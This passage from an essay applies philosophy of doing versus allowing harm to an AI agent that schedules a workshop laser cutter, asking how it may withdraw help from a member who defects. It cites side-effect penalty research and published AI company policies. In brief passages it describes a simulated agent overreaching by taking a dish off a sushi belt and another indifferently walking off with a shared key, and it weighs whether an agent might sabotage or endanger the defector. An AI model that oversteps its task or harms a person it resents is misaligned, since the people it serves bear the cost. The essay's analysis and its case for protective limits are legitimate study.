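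The enemy who removes the net kills the jumper, because he did not provide it. The firefighter who removes it lets the jumper die, because he provided the net and it has not yet caught anyone. The same goes for the respirator, which needs continued support from the hospital, and the payment to the village, which has not gone through. In another case, a worker seals a cracked pipe after an earthquake, keeping poison out of the water supply, and removes the seal a year later. Although he provided the protection, it was working without further help, so he kills the people who drink the water.

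Liu and Woollard each give a counterexample to the third factor. Liu imagines lending a friend a fur coat in a mountain storm and taking it back when the cold becomes deadly. The coat is already protecting the friend and needs no effort from its owner, yet taking it back seems to let the friend die rather than kill them. Woollard changes Impoverished Village so that the interest on your savings has been feeding the village automatically for more than a year. Stopping this still seems to allow harm rather than do it, as long as the money is yours.

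McMahan can reply that he understands "self-sustaining" narrowly, so protection that draws on the provider's own resources does not qualify, even if the provider need do nothing to maintain it. That covers the coat and the savings but causes a problem in Gallows. If the trapdoor belongs to the person at the lever, then holding the man up draws on that person's property, and opening it would count as merely letting him die. A mixed account can adopt Rickless's answer that nothing was threatening the man until someone pulled the lever, so whoever pulled it started the harm. A similar case could easily arise in the workshop. Ruben's designs might be on storage set aside for the agent, and if the agent reclaimed the space, it would erase files that were in no danger.

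In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), Persson and Savulescu raise the deeper objection that the test brings in the moral judgement it should help to support. If resources "properly belong" to someone, that person may rightfully use them, so McMahan seems to classify some removals as letting die because they are permissible. They add that, by this test, a man who empties his own aquarium lets his own fish die but kills one that had slipped in from the sea. They argue instead that removing life-supporting aid always causes the death, whoever provided the aid, though removing it may still be permissible.

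This objection is serious for anyone who uses the distinction to prove that withdrawal is more acceptable than injury, because the argument would be circular. It is less damaging for a designer who has already decided who may use what and needs a consistent way to apply that decision. Liu's version explicitly assumes such a decision, since it counts removing a barrier as doing harm when the barrier would have held without further effort from the remover and the remover has no authority to remove it.

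### A test for the agent

These arguments support a short series of questions, which the agent should take in order, stopping at the first yes:

1. Does the action start the harm, or push along a harm already under way? If so, the agent does harm, whoever owns the means.
2. Is the agent only ceasing to make an effort? If so, it allows harm, unless it created the danger earlier.
3. Is it removing a barrier that belongs to the person at risk, or to someone else who has not agreed? If so, it does harm.
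4. Is it removing a barrier of its own? It allows harm if the barrier needs its continued effort or resources. It does harm if it has handed the barrier over and the barrier works by itself.

The questions give the intuitive answer in all the cases above, and the first question settles Gallows. The agent legally owns nothing, but Woollard's looser idea of belonging is enough for something to count as "its own", and the workshop has allotted the agent certain hours, storage and computing time. McMahan also allows that one person can act on another's behalf, so the agent can withdraw what the workshop has authorised it to withdraw.

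**Declining a new request.** The agent already holds the slot and Ruben has no claim to it, so refusing his request allows whatever loss follows. This is true on every account if unanswered requests lapse. But many calendars confirm any request that nobody rejects within a day. Ruben would then get the slot if the agent did nothing, so Donagan's test would count the rejection as doing harm. Whether the agent does harm should not depend on a software company's default setting, which is a reason to prefer Woollard's account here.

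**No longer warning of errors.** Suppose the agent checks members' cutting files and warns them when the settings could start a fire. If it stops doing this for Ruben, it stops making an effort, so it allows any fire that results. Quinn described a similar case, in which a helpful man regularly refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace but one day goes to save some friends instead. The neighbour freezes, and the man has let him die. It makes no difference that the neighbour was safe as long as the visits continued. If the booking page still shows a green tick beside files nobody has checked, however, the agent is giving Ruben false information. If he relies on it, the resulting fire is much closer to harm the agent has done.

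**Deleting a safeguard the agent installed.** If the smoke program runs on the cutter's own controller and needs nothing more from the agent, it resembles the sealed pipe, and deleting it does harm. If it runs on computing time allotted to the agent, it resembles the interest from the savings account, and ending it allows harm. The two programs might look identical to Ruben, so when the agent installs a safeguard, it should record whether it is giving or lending it.

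**Removing a safeguard that others installed.** If another member fitted the smoke detector, the agent is in the enemy's position and does harm by removing it. If the manager fitted it and asks for its removal, the agent acts for the provider, and this could count as allowing harm under McMahan's test. Timing also matters on Woollard's account, because Ruben is using the cutter and its fittings while he works.

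In the Craft World simulation, an indifferent agent walked off with a key that both agents needed. Donagan's test gives different answers depending on when we imagine the agent doing nothing. If it had done nothing before picking up the key, the other agent could have used it, so picking it up and leaving does harm. But if it had frozen with the key already in its hand, the other agent would be no better off, so leaving seems to change nothing. Bennett shows how this second comparison can mislead with the case of a man who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest, where she will suffocate if he stays still. The key belongs to both agents in turn, so taking it away does harm. If the agent had brought its own key and taken it home again, it would only have been ending a favour.

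### When the agent started the danger earlier

Suppose that last week, at Ruben's request, the agent scheduled a job that will run the cutter unattended on Friday. It now learns that he will have his hands inside the machine at that time. It could cancel the job or warn him. If it does neither, that failure is an omission, but the agent created the danger by scheduling the job.

Philosophers discuss failing to stop one's own earlier act from causing harm as letting oneself do harm. In an example based on Jason Hanna's, someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* (2021) describes two conflicting intuitions about such cases. If the poisoner can either warn the one victim or save two drowning strangers, she ought to warn the victim, which suggests that staying silent is worse than ordinary cases of allowing harm. But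 if two people are about to drink and she can reach them only by running over a stranger, she ought not to run the stranger over, which suggests that staying silent is less serious than doing harm now.

Ingmar Persson doubts that either intuition survives scrutiny. He finds it mysterious that our present actions should have special importance, and self-indulgent to care more about rights violations we commit ourselves. Unruh thinks the best way to keep both intuitions is to treat these cases as an unusual form of allowing harm, in which people have an additional reason to act because the danger comes from their own agency.

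A considerate agent that has withdrawn help from Ruben therefore need not warn him about a fault that another member left in the machine. If a job the agent itself started could hurt him, it should still cancel the job or warn him, and it should use the harm weight, not the help weight, to decide how much trouble to take. It should not protect him by hurting somebody else. To follow this rule, the agent has to keep a list of the processes it has started and who could be in their way.

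Sometimes the agent has already tried to repair its mistake. In Hanna's Two Buttons, a person has endangered five people and then pressed a button that will save them but kill one other person. A second button would undo the first. Hanna suggests that she must press it, because she should never have pressed the first. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and pressing the second button would put them back in danger. Suppose an agent's faulty update threatens five members' files, and its patch shifts the damage onto Ruben's. The agent would face the same problem in deciding whether to undo the patch. The doing-allowing distinction doesn't resolve it, and Ruben's being a defector makes it tempting to leave the damage with him.

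The table shows where the accounts divide over the six cases. "Does" and "allows" refer to harm.

| Case | Donagan | Foot, as usually read | Quinn | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a new request | Allows, unless requests succeed by default | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| No longer warning | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Deleting its own self-running safeguard | Does | Allows | Does | Depends whose resources it uses | Depends whose resources it uses |
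| Removing a safeguard Ruben fitted | Does | Allows | Does | Does | Does |
| Leaving with the shared key | Depends on the moment | Unclear | Does | Does | Does |
| Not stopping its own earlier process | Allows | Allows | Allows, unless it wants the process to run | Allows | Allows |

The last row concerns only the later failure to stop the process. If the process injures Ruben, the agent has also done harm by starting it. Foot's verdicts on safeguards differ from the others, and Woollard's overview suggests changing them by counting the removal of a victim's own barrier as sustaining the harm.

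### The baseline in a side-effect penalty

AI researchers faced a version of this problem when they tried to stop agents from causing damage that the agents' instructions did not mention. A side-effect penalty lowers an agent's score for making unnecessary changes to its surroundings, and the designer has to choose a baseline against which to measure those changes.

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent found things. The objective with separate help and harm weights used this baseline as V(start), the person's expected return before the agent acts. But things also get worse by themselves. If V(start) is Ruben's return with a flat sheet of plywood, and damp then warps the sheet, the agent loses points for the warping, so it will work to prevent it even though it has supposedly withdrawn help. Similarly, in Alice's garden, an agent with a help weight of zero and a harm weight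 of 10 would still build the fence unless V(start) already allows for Bob's walk across her flowers.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, showed how an agent can overreach in this way. They rewarded a simulated agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, and placed it in a sushi restaurant where a belt was carrying a dish to a customer. The agent took the dish off the belt, because no future task could involve the dish once someone had eaten it. When the researchers then compared the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, it left the dish alone. They describe this baseline as a default course of action, in which bad things may happen but the agent does not cause them.

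This is Donagan's test in numerical form. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose the baseline, so a designer could also use the agent's usual policy. Suppose Ruben can expect 10 points from a week's cutting if the agent checks his files and 6 if it doesn't. If the agent stops checking, his loss is zero with inaction as the baseline, because he would have had 6 anyway, but 4 with the usual policy as the baseline, because he would have had 10. In the second case, if the harm weight is 1 and the checks take only 1 point of effort, the agent will keep making them.

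The usual-policy baseline has some appeal because people come to rely on routine protection. But it would mean that the agent could almost never stop doing people habitual favours without harming them. Ruben would benefit most, having received the most favours. The baseline also excuses habitual injuries. If the agent had always vented fumes into the room, another afternoon of fumes would not count as a loss.

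A designer can include the agent's help in the baseline by accident. If the designer estimates V(start) from Ruben's results over a period when the agent was checking his files, the estimate includes the value of those checks. The agent will then treat stopping them as a harm, even though nobody decided that it should.

Inaction is therefore the better starting point, but we still have to decide when the imagined inaction begins. Krakovna and colleagues compare doing nothing since the start of the task with doing nothing from the latest step onwards. In their example, an agent opens the door of a house to go to a shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Under the step-by-step comparison, the agent loses points for opening the door but gains nothing by closing it, because once the door is open, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase. They therefore recommend measuring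 from the start of the task.

Withdrawing consideration from a defector complicates that recommendation. The next table shows whether Ruben is worse off relative to each baseline, assuming that the agent has always been generous to him and that unanswered requests lapse.

| Case | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the latest step | Usual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a new request | No | No | Yes |
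| No longer warning | No | No | Yes |
| Deleting its own self-running safeguard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a safeguard Ruben fitted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving with the shared key | Yes | No, once it holds the key | Yes |
| Not stopping its own earlier process | Yes | No | Only if it usually stops them |

Deleting the smoke program causes Ruben no loss if the loss is measured from the start, because an agent that had never acted would never have written it. The agent's own dangerous job on Friday causes him no loss if the loss is measured from the latest step, because the job is already in the calendar. If the agent calculates both losses and uses the larger, its answers match those of the four questions in all six cases, provided the smoke program runs on the cutter's controller.

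The combined rule is still too strict about loans. If the agent stops the program when it is running on the agent's own computing time, or takes back a coat it lent, the step-by-step comparison counts this as a loss, while McMahan, Liu and Woollard see only the end of a favour. The designer would have to list what belongs to the agent and exempt it. The designer would also have to keep the "start" fixed. If the software resets it every midnight, the job the agent scheduled last week will be part of the starting conditions by Friday morning, and the agent will no longer have any reason to stop it.

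## Deciding what a defector may lose and what they keep

If the agent stops checking Ruben's files, it allows any fire that follows, whereas if it deletes a smoke program that runs by itself, it does him harm. Whether it may do either is a separate question. Withdrawing help is the milder response only if allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, for software as well as for people. There must also be a limit to the harm the agent may allow, since otherwise letting Ruben burn to death would count as an acceptable way to withdraw help.

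### Is allowing harm easier to justify?

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He imagined Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bathtub, and Jones, who plans to drown his own cousin but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels made the cases alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Because Jones seems just as bad as Smith, Rachels concluded that something else must explain why typical killings are worse than typical cases of letting die.

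The same pair of cases could arise in the workshop. One agent wipes Ruben's designs to get back at him. Another is about to do the same, sees that the overnight clean-up will wipe them anyway, and lets it run. Few people would think better of the second agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections to every step of Rachels's argument. Scott Hill denies that the cases are alike, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, while Smith could not have simply let the boy die. Hill also imagines a man who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him rather than leave him. He thinks this is worse than what Smith or Jones did. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan, though a critic of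 the distinction between killing and letting die, objects to generalising from one pair of cases. A factor can matter in some cases and not in others, because moral factors may interact instead of adding up.

Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful to a designer. He held that the distinction concerns the strength of a right, because overriding someone's right not to be harmed takes much more justification than overriding their right to be helped. An unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can still be equally bad. Quinn points out that the police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified entry by the police is at least as wrong, and perhaps worse. Similarly, the two spiteful agents may be equally at fault. But an agent busy with an urgent repair might be entitled to leave the clean-up running, though the repair would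 not entitle it to wipe the files itself.

*Doing, Allowing, and the State* illustrates the difference in strength between reasons to help and reasons not to harm with a driver on the way to save five people from drowning. The driver can reach them in time only by running over someone who has fallen on the road and broken a leg. It seems clear that the driver must not do this. Suppose an agent in the driver's place has a help weight h and a harm weight k, and counts each life as 1. Driving on gains 5h and loses k, so the agent stops only if k is more than five times h. A considerate agent that gives both weights the same value would run the person over. The distinction therefore affects how an agent should treat everyone, not only defectors. If no number of rescues could justify the killing, no finite ratio between the weights can express the rule.

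Quinn also tried to explain why the right against harm should be stronger. He argued that if we were allowed to injure or kill a person whenever others would gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this argument doesn't single out the right against harm, because we could also give people some say over their bodies by ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

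Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, answers with the idea of imposition, which happens when one person's conduct or needs intrude on what belongs to another. My laptop is not really mine if other people may use it whenever they want, or if I have to type out strangers' work on it whenever this would benefit them more than it would harm me. So for something to belong to me, there must be a constraint against others harming it, and I must have permission to let harm happen instead of putting it at their service. Neither the constraint nor the permission is absolute, and Woollard thinks people must make substantial sacrifices in an emergency that involves them personally.

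Jonathan Bennett denied that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has any moral weight of its own. He drew it by counting an agent's alternatives, and saw nothing in such a count that could make doing harm worse. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting someone die because it is usually easy to avoid killing, while saving a life often takes trouble. Where both are equally difficult to avoid, he found no moral difference. This is a problem for software designers, because starting a clean-up and cancelling one may each take a single command. If Bennett is right, an agent that withdraws help has to show that the help would have taken too much from somebody else, and cannot defend itself by saying that it only allowed the loss.

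*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a related objection, that the distinction is not important in the right way to potential victims. Ruben's designs are gone whether the agent wiped them or let the clean-up wipe them. A possible reply, found in Kamm's work, is that someone we let die loses only the life that our help would have given them, and that people have a stronger claim to what they have without our help. On this view, Ruben has a weaker complaint if he loses an hour he could have had only through the agent's generosity than if he loses an hour he had booked.

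Some psychologists suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm owes its appeal to wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When told the safer plan would "save" 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would "die." Perhaps we object more to doing harm than to allowing it because we see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain. In Kamm's counterexample, a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives, and one healthy person is blocking the road. Death would be a loss for any of the six, yet it still seems wrong to run over the one.

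Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral judgement of an action influences whether they classify it as doing or allowing. Someone who thinks Ruben deserved it may therefore describe deleting his files as merely withdrawing consideration. It is safer to settle which actions count as harm before anyone knows who the defector will be.

### Does the permission extend to a machine?

Woollard argues that the constraint against doing harm protects the victim and the permission to allow harm protects the agent. Ruben has a body and belongings to protect whether a person or a program threatens them. It is much less clear that a calendar program has anything of its own to protect.

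Kamm made a similar division in 2020. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons against harm that rest on the victim's status arguably apply to both. Reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. Samuel Scheffler's defence of the distinction may also not apply to machines. He argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements must already accept a special responsibility for what they do, and it is uncertain whether software can hold itself to any requirement.

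Woollard considers the victim's side using a case in which a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. She thinks the car should have to stop, as a human driver would have to, and that a constraint against doing harm best explains why.

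One objection is that machines are not agents. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves place them closer to earthquakes than to people, and an earthquake doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Woollard answers that we already extend the constraint to objects. If a driver freezes with fear while the car skids into someone, we treat the driver as having done what the car did. Society could similarly decide to treat an owner as acting through a driverless car, or to treat the car as if it were an agent. So being a machine does not excuse the workshop agent for setting Ruben's harm weight to zero.

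In an example by Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an empty driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, who would die. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible and asks for whom the requirement would be too demanding. The car's body doesn't belong to it the way a person's body belongs to them. The programmers have to write some response to the situation anyway, so requiring "intervene" need not demand more of them than requiring "brake". The requirement might be too demanding for people if the law left them open to prosecution, or if the feature were very hard to build. Otherwise, a society could let driverless cars onto the road on condition that they minimise deaths whenever possible.

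If a driverless car is carrying passengers, using it for a rescue may endanger them. A human driver could refuse to take the risk because nobody has to put their own body at other people's service. The passengers in the driverless car are not being asked to do anything, so Woollard thinks they are protected by a constraint against harming them in this way.

The workshop agent is in much the same position as the car. When it refuses Ruben a slot, the hour it saves helps the owner, who needs the repair income, and members who want to book the cutter. Their interests can justify the refusal, but the agent being tired of Ruben can't if it has no interests of its own.

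The permission to withhold help may therefore belong to the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent. The workshop's owner could tell the agent to keep giving way to Ruben, perhaps because he is new, and the agent would have no permission of its own to refuse. The owner could also tell it to stop giving way, but could not authorise it to hurt Ruben, because the constraint against harm rests on Ruben's claims, which the owner cannot waive.

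The permission to withhold help is therefore also weakest where helping takes almost nothing from anybody. A person who ignores a stranger's danger may at least plead fear or exhaustion, but the agent needs only a moment of computing time to send a one-line warning. Woollard adds that permissions to withhold resources are much weaker than permissions to withhold the use of one's body, and depend more on a society's conventions. A regulator could therefore require any agent that runs dangerous machinery to warn whoever is using it.

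An agent that controls all the bookings resembles a small government, and some legal theorists deny that governments can rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule compare two packages of policies against murder that differ only in that one includes the death penalty and, by assumption, leads to fewer deaths overall. They argue that a government that chooses the other package is still acting, so it is as involved in the extra murders as it would be in an execution. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that both packages involve government activity, but only one involves killing particular people. The same reply applies to an agent choosing between a booking policy that includes sabotaging defectors and one that doesn't.

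According to the paper, taking on a special responsibility for some people also doesn't increase the harm one may do to others. A firefighter on duty has a stronger obligation than a passer-by to save the five drowning people, but still may not run over the person in the road. In the workshop, the agent may owe the other members a reliable calendar, but it can't provide one by injuring Ruben.

Second, avoiding harm can require action and money. Stephen Holmes and Sunstein point out that a state needs rules, monitors and enforcement to keep from jailing innocent people. A driver who has strayed onto the pavement has to turn the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The workshop agent may need a camera to check that nobody's hands are in the cutter before it starts a job. A designer who cuts off Ruben's services might include the camera, since it looks like one of them. But it has to stay on,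 because without it the agent itself could injure him.

The conclusion that the permission belongs to the operator assumes that the agent has no interests of its own. Christian List holds that machines lack consciousness and so can have only the rights that serve those who do matter in themselves, and Woollard finds this view plausible. If a future agent could suffer, it might have its own permission to walk away from a person who mistreated it, but it would still have to respect Ruben's claim not to be harmed.

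### Withdrawing help so that someone loses by it

If the agent stops reordering Ruben's plywood because it wants to save money, his inconvenience is a side effect. If it stops so that he will miss the plywood and start releasing slots, his loss is the means by which the plan works, since the plan would fail if he didn't mind. According to the doctrine of double effect, an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is merely foreseen. Withdrawal used as a deterrent therefore looks uncomfortably like imposing a cost.

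Woollard describes a case in which I see a log rolling towards my enemy at the bottom of a hill. I could stop it with a large stone, but I do nothing because I want him hurt. Woollard thinks I may have acted wrongly but have not done harm. She uses the case against Quinn. On his view, an agent that lets the clean-up run because it wants Ruben to lose his designs has done him harm, whereas on Woollard's view it has allowed harm for a bad reason.

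So a hostile purpose need not turn a withdrawal into an injury, but it might still make the withdrawal wrong. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that whether an act is permissible generally depends on the reasons for and against it rather than on the intention behind it, which matters more for judging the person. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will not find this answer sufficient.

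Workers on strike withhold their labour to make their employer lose money. Most people think this can be permissible, because the employer has no claim to unlimited work on any terms, but they think differently if nurses walk out and leave an emergency ward unstaffed. Both strikes are intended to cause a loss, so the difference must lie in what the strikers withhold and who needs it. Similarly, the agent may hope that Ruben will miss having first pick of the slots, which was always a favour, but it may not hope that an unchecked file will set fire to his sleeve.

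Withdrawing help as a deterrent can also escalate into imposing a cost if the agent tries to stop others from providing that help. Suppose another member, Ana, offers to order Ruben's plywood for him. This weakens the deterrent, but an agent that has only withdrawn its own help will let her do it. If it cancels her order, it is acting to keep Ruben from benefiting, which imposes a cost on him. Testers can check for this without knowing the agent's intentions by giving it a chance to block someone else's help and seeing whether it does.

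### What wrongdoing suspends

Permission to withhold favours does not settle how much of a person's ordinary moral protection depends on good behaviour. P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is the usual starting point for this question. It discusses resentment and indignation, the attitudes people take towards those who show them ill will or indifference. Strawson thought that these attitudes involve a partial and temporary withdrawal of goodwill, and weaken the ordinary demand that the offender be spared suffering. But people who feel them still regard the offender as a member of the moral community who has failed to meet its demands.

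Strawson also described when resentment is out of place. Someone may not have known what they were doing, may have had no choice, or, like a young child, may not yet be able to take full part in ordinary moral relationships. If Ruben's software is failing to send his releases, or his employer has threatened to sack him, the agent has no reason to withdraw goodwill, although it may still have to protect the other members' bookings. If he is fourteen, explaining the rule makes more sense than holding him to it.

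Strawson doesn't say where the withdrawal should stop. He connected resentment with a readiness to accept the offender's punishment, so his account covers more than lost favours. Scanlon sets a more definite limit. He thinks that blaming someone means changing your relationship with them in response to the attitudes they have shown. If you learn that a friend has been mocking you at parties, you might stop confiding in him and looking forward to his company. We may also withhold trust from wrongdoers in general, refuse to start joint projects with them and be less ready to help with their own projects. But Scanlon thinks that even people who care nothing for others keep some basic claims. We may not hurt or kill them, and we must help them when they are in dire need and keep our promises to them.

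This division fits Ruben's case well. He shares the cutter with the agent under an informal arrangement and has stopped doing his part, so the agent can stop doing the corresponding part. His claim not to be injured never depended on that arrangement; the agent wouldn't injure a visitor who had never released a slot, either.

Forfeiture theories seem to allow more. They hold that wrongdoers can lose rights, which would explain why hitting a murderous attacker in self-defence doesn't wrong them. In the seventeenth century, John Locke compared a murderer to a lion or a tiger, which anyone may destroy. Modern versions are usually much narrower. An attacker becomes liable only to the harm needed to stop the attack, and that harm must be proportionate to the threat. A victim may not shoot if they can escape through an open door, or if they would only be preventing a petty theft.

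Both limits count against harsh treatment of Ruben. The agent can end its losses by declining his requests, so it doesn't also need to wipe his files to protect itself. Indifference also fails the test of proportion, since the defector in the Craft World simulation lost far more by it than the agent gained. A harsher response might be necessary to deter him, but only if withdrawing help would not. Even then, under most forfeiture theories, the harm to Ruben would have to be in proportion to a few stolen hours on a laser cutter.

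Forfeiture can also be much more dangerous if it isn't tied to a particular threat. Medieval English courts could outlaw a person who failed to appear after repeated summonses. In the early period, anybody could kill an outlaw, and lawyers said he bore the wolf's head. The court didn't need to do anything more to him, because removing the law's protection exposed him to everyone's violence. Some outlaws had fled serious charges, but the procedure punished absence, so it could also catch someone who had never received the summons.

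A program can make someone an outlaw by accident. Suppose the workshop agent records who owns which plywood and keeps members from taking each other's. If it stops protecting Ruben's, it takes nothing from him itself, but the other members will soon learn that they can. Agents that share a list of defectors could also shut him out of several workshops at once, perhaps because of a fault in his calendar.

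### What Ruben keeps

Scanlon's duty to help people in dire need supports the first protection, a warning of danger to life. Suppose another member leaves a fault in the cutter that could electrocute Ruben. If the agent stayed silent, it would be allowing his death rather than causing it, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not by itself require it to speak. But the agent should warn him, because the warning takes almost nothing from the workshop and he may have no other way of finding out. It should also keep checking his files for settings that could start a fire, though it may stop suggesting ways to get cleaner cuts. An agent with a help weight of zero has no reason to do any of this, so the designer has to add the duty separately.

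Ruben also keeps his protection against being harmed as a side effect, so an agent may not be indifferent to harming him. If it exposes him to fumes to finish a job sooner, it causes him a loss that he did nothing to become liable to, and the constraint against doing harm applies to it as it would to a person. The agent should give harm to Ruben the same weight as harm to any other member.

The agent needs to take extra care if Ruben depends on it. The agent's own help often creates this dependence. Ruben may have stopped keeping copies of his designs because the agent stored them, or stopped checking the extractor fan because the agent always did. Ending such help without notice leaves him worse protected than if the agent had never offered it. The agent should tell him what it will stop doing and give him time to make another arrangement. If no other arrangement is possible, because only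 the agent can lock the door or see who has taken what, it should keep enforcing the common rules on his behalf. Children and people in distress need still more care, since they may be unable to find help elsewhere even with notice.

Finally, the loss shouldn't fall on third parties. Ana has forfeited nothing by sharing a bench with Ruben, and neither has the neighbour who is waiting for him to cut parts for a wheelchair ramp. If the agent stops maintaining the extractor fan whenever Ruben is in the room, everyone there breathes the fumes. Giving him last choice of the free slots hurts other people much less. It may still delay the ramp, so the agent should look for a way to withdraw that affects Ruben's hobby projects first.

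These four protections, together with Scanlon's duty to keep promises, give the following division.

| | Ruben may lose | Ruben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter time | Slots the agent used to give up for him | Hours it has already confirmed |
| Materials | Reordering of his plywood | Plywood he has bought, and protection from theft |
| File checks | Advice on better cuts | Warnings of fire or injury |
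| Storage | Free space for new designs | Existing designs, or time to collect them |

The floor also limits the damage when the agent is wrong about someone. If Ruben's calendar turns out to have been faulty, the agent can apologise and give him first pick of next month's slots, but it can't undo a serious injury. Similarly, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company told its models to prefer reversible approaches and to minimise and disclose irreversible actions.

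A defector who knows about the floor can gain very little by exploiting it. Ruben could claim that his life was in danger whenever he wanted attention. A false alarm might get him a warning or a call to the emergency services, but it wouldn't get him an hour on the cutter.

### What companies allow their models to withhold

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, intended for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic has instructed it not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can immediately start a new one or edit earlier messages to continue the old one from that point.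 Their other conversations are unaffected.

This withdrawal is narrow and leaves the user a guaranteed minimum, yet Anthropic introduced it mainly for the model's sake. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed what the company called "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but regards a way out as a precaution with little downside. If Claude does have interests, the permission to withdraw may belong partly to Claude. Anthropic still withholds that permission when someone is in imminent danger.

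*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic published to guide its models' values and behaviour, leaves many decisions about withholding help to the operator. A business can restrict what Claude does for its users without giving a reason, as long as a legitimate reason is plausible. In one example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather. A sensible new employee would assume that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would tell a customer who asked that they couldn't discuss it. Claude should do the same. An open refusal would at least let Ruben know that he had to look elsewhere. The constitution also gives users some entitlements that operators cannot override, and says that failing to help is never automatically safe.

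The constitution comes closer to the problem of defectors when it discusses people and agents Claude is not acting for. If Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest and considerate towards the person on the other side, but should not represent their interests. This is close to withdrawing help while still avoiding harm. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they maintain basic courtesy too, and can treat them with suspicion if they become adversarial. The constitution attaches no such condition to Claude's concern for human wellbeing.

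OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, also gives businesses broad latitude to restrict what a model does. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says it trusts competition to discourage businesses from being too restrictive. That argument depends on users having a good outside option, and a member with only one workshop nearby doesn't have one. A model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly. According to OpenAI, the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

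On danger to life, the October text commits OpenAI to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. Subject to OpenAI's usage policies, it encourages outside developers to do the same but doesn't require it. Someone building a workshop agent on an OpenAI model would therefore do well to write Ruben's warnings into the design. A December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, when there is a credible risk, the model should put prevention and early intervention first and encourage the teenager to involve a trusted adult. A fourteen-year-old Ruben would need this kind of extra care.

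The October version also tells the model to default to inaction when two of its most basic rules conflict. This reflects the idea that allowing harm is easier to justify than doing it, but it would be a poor general rule for an agent that has already started something dangerous. For example, if the agent has scheduled the cutter to run on Friday when Ruben's hands will be inside it, he will be injured unless the agent acts.

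Companies can also withdraw a whole service. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may revoke access over conduct such as threats, harassment or violence, and that it uses automated systems to flag accounts for assessment. This goes much further than ending one chat, because a banned user also loses any safety information the service would have given them. That loss is small if they can get the same information elsewhere, but losing the account would be serious if it also controlled the lock on their front door.

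Ruben would probably not trigger any of these sanctions, since he is polite, threatens nobody and asks only for slots that members are allowed to request. Ending the conversation would not trouble him much either, because he could open a new one and ask for Thursday afternoon.

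## Calculating whether withdrawal is enough to deter

Losing the agent's slots would hurt Ruben every week, unlike a closed conversation, but that might not be enough to change his behaviour. To find out, we need his payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table and a number for how much he cares about later weeks.

That number is the discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A point next week is worth δ points to Ruben today, a point the week after is worth δ², and so on. δ can also stand for the chance that the arrangement lasts another week. If Ruben values all weeks equally but has a probability δ of remaining a member from each week to the next, the calculation gives the same result, and he can expect to be a member for 1/(1 − δ) weeks including this one, or ten weeks if δ is 0.9.

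### Permanent withdrawal

Suppose the agent gives up slots until Ruben first defects, and never does so again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If Ruben always cooperates, he gets R = 3 every week. If he defects, he gets T = 4 this week and P = 1 in every later week, since he has no reason to release slots to an agent that releases none. Cooperating pays at least as well when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

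which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the threshold for δ is 1/3. Defecting gains Ruben 1 point now and loses him 2 in each later week, so withdrawal is enough to deter him if he expects at least a week and a half of membership. People do respond to δ in such games. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) reports that among players told that a robot would withdraw permanently, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at a δ of 0.1 to 76% at 0.7.

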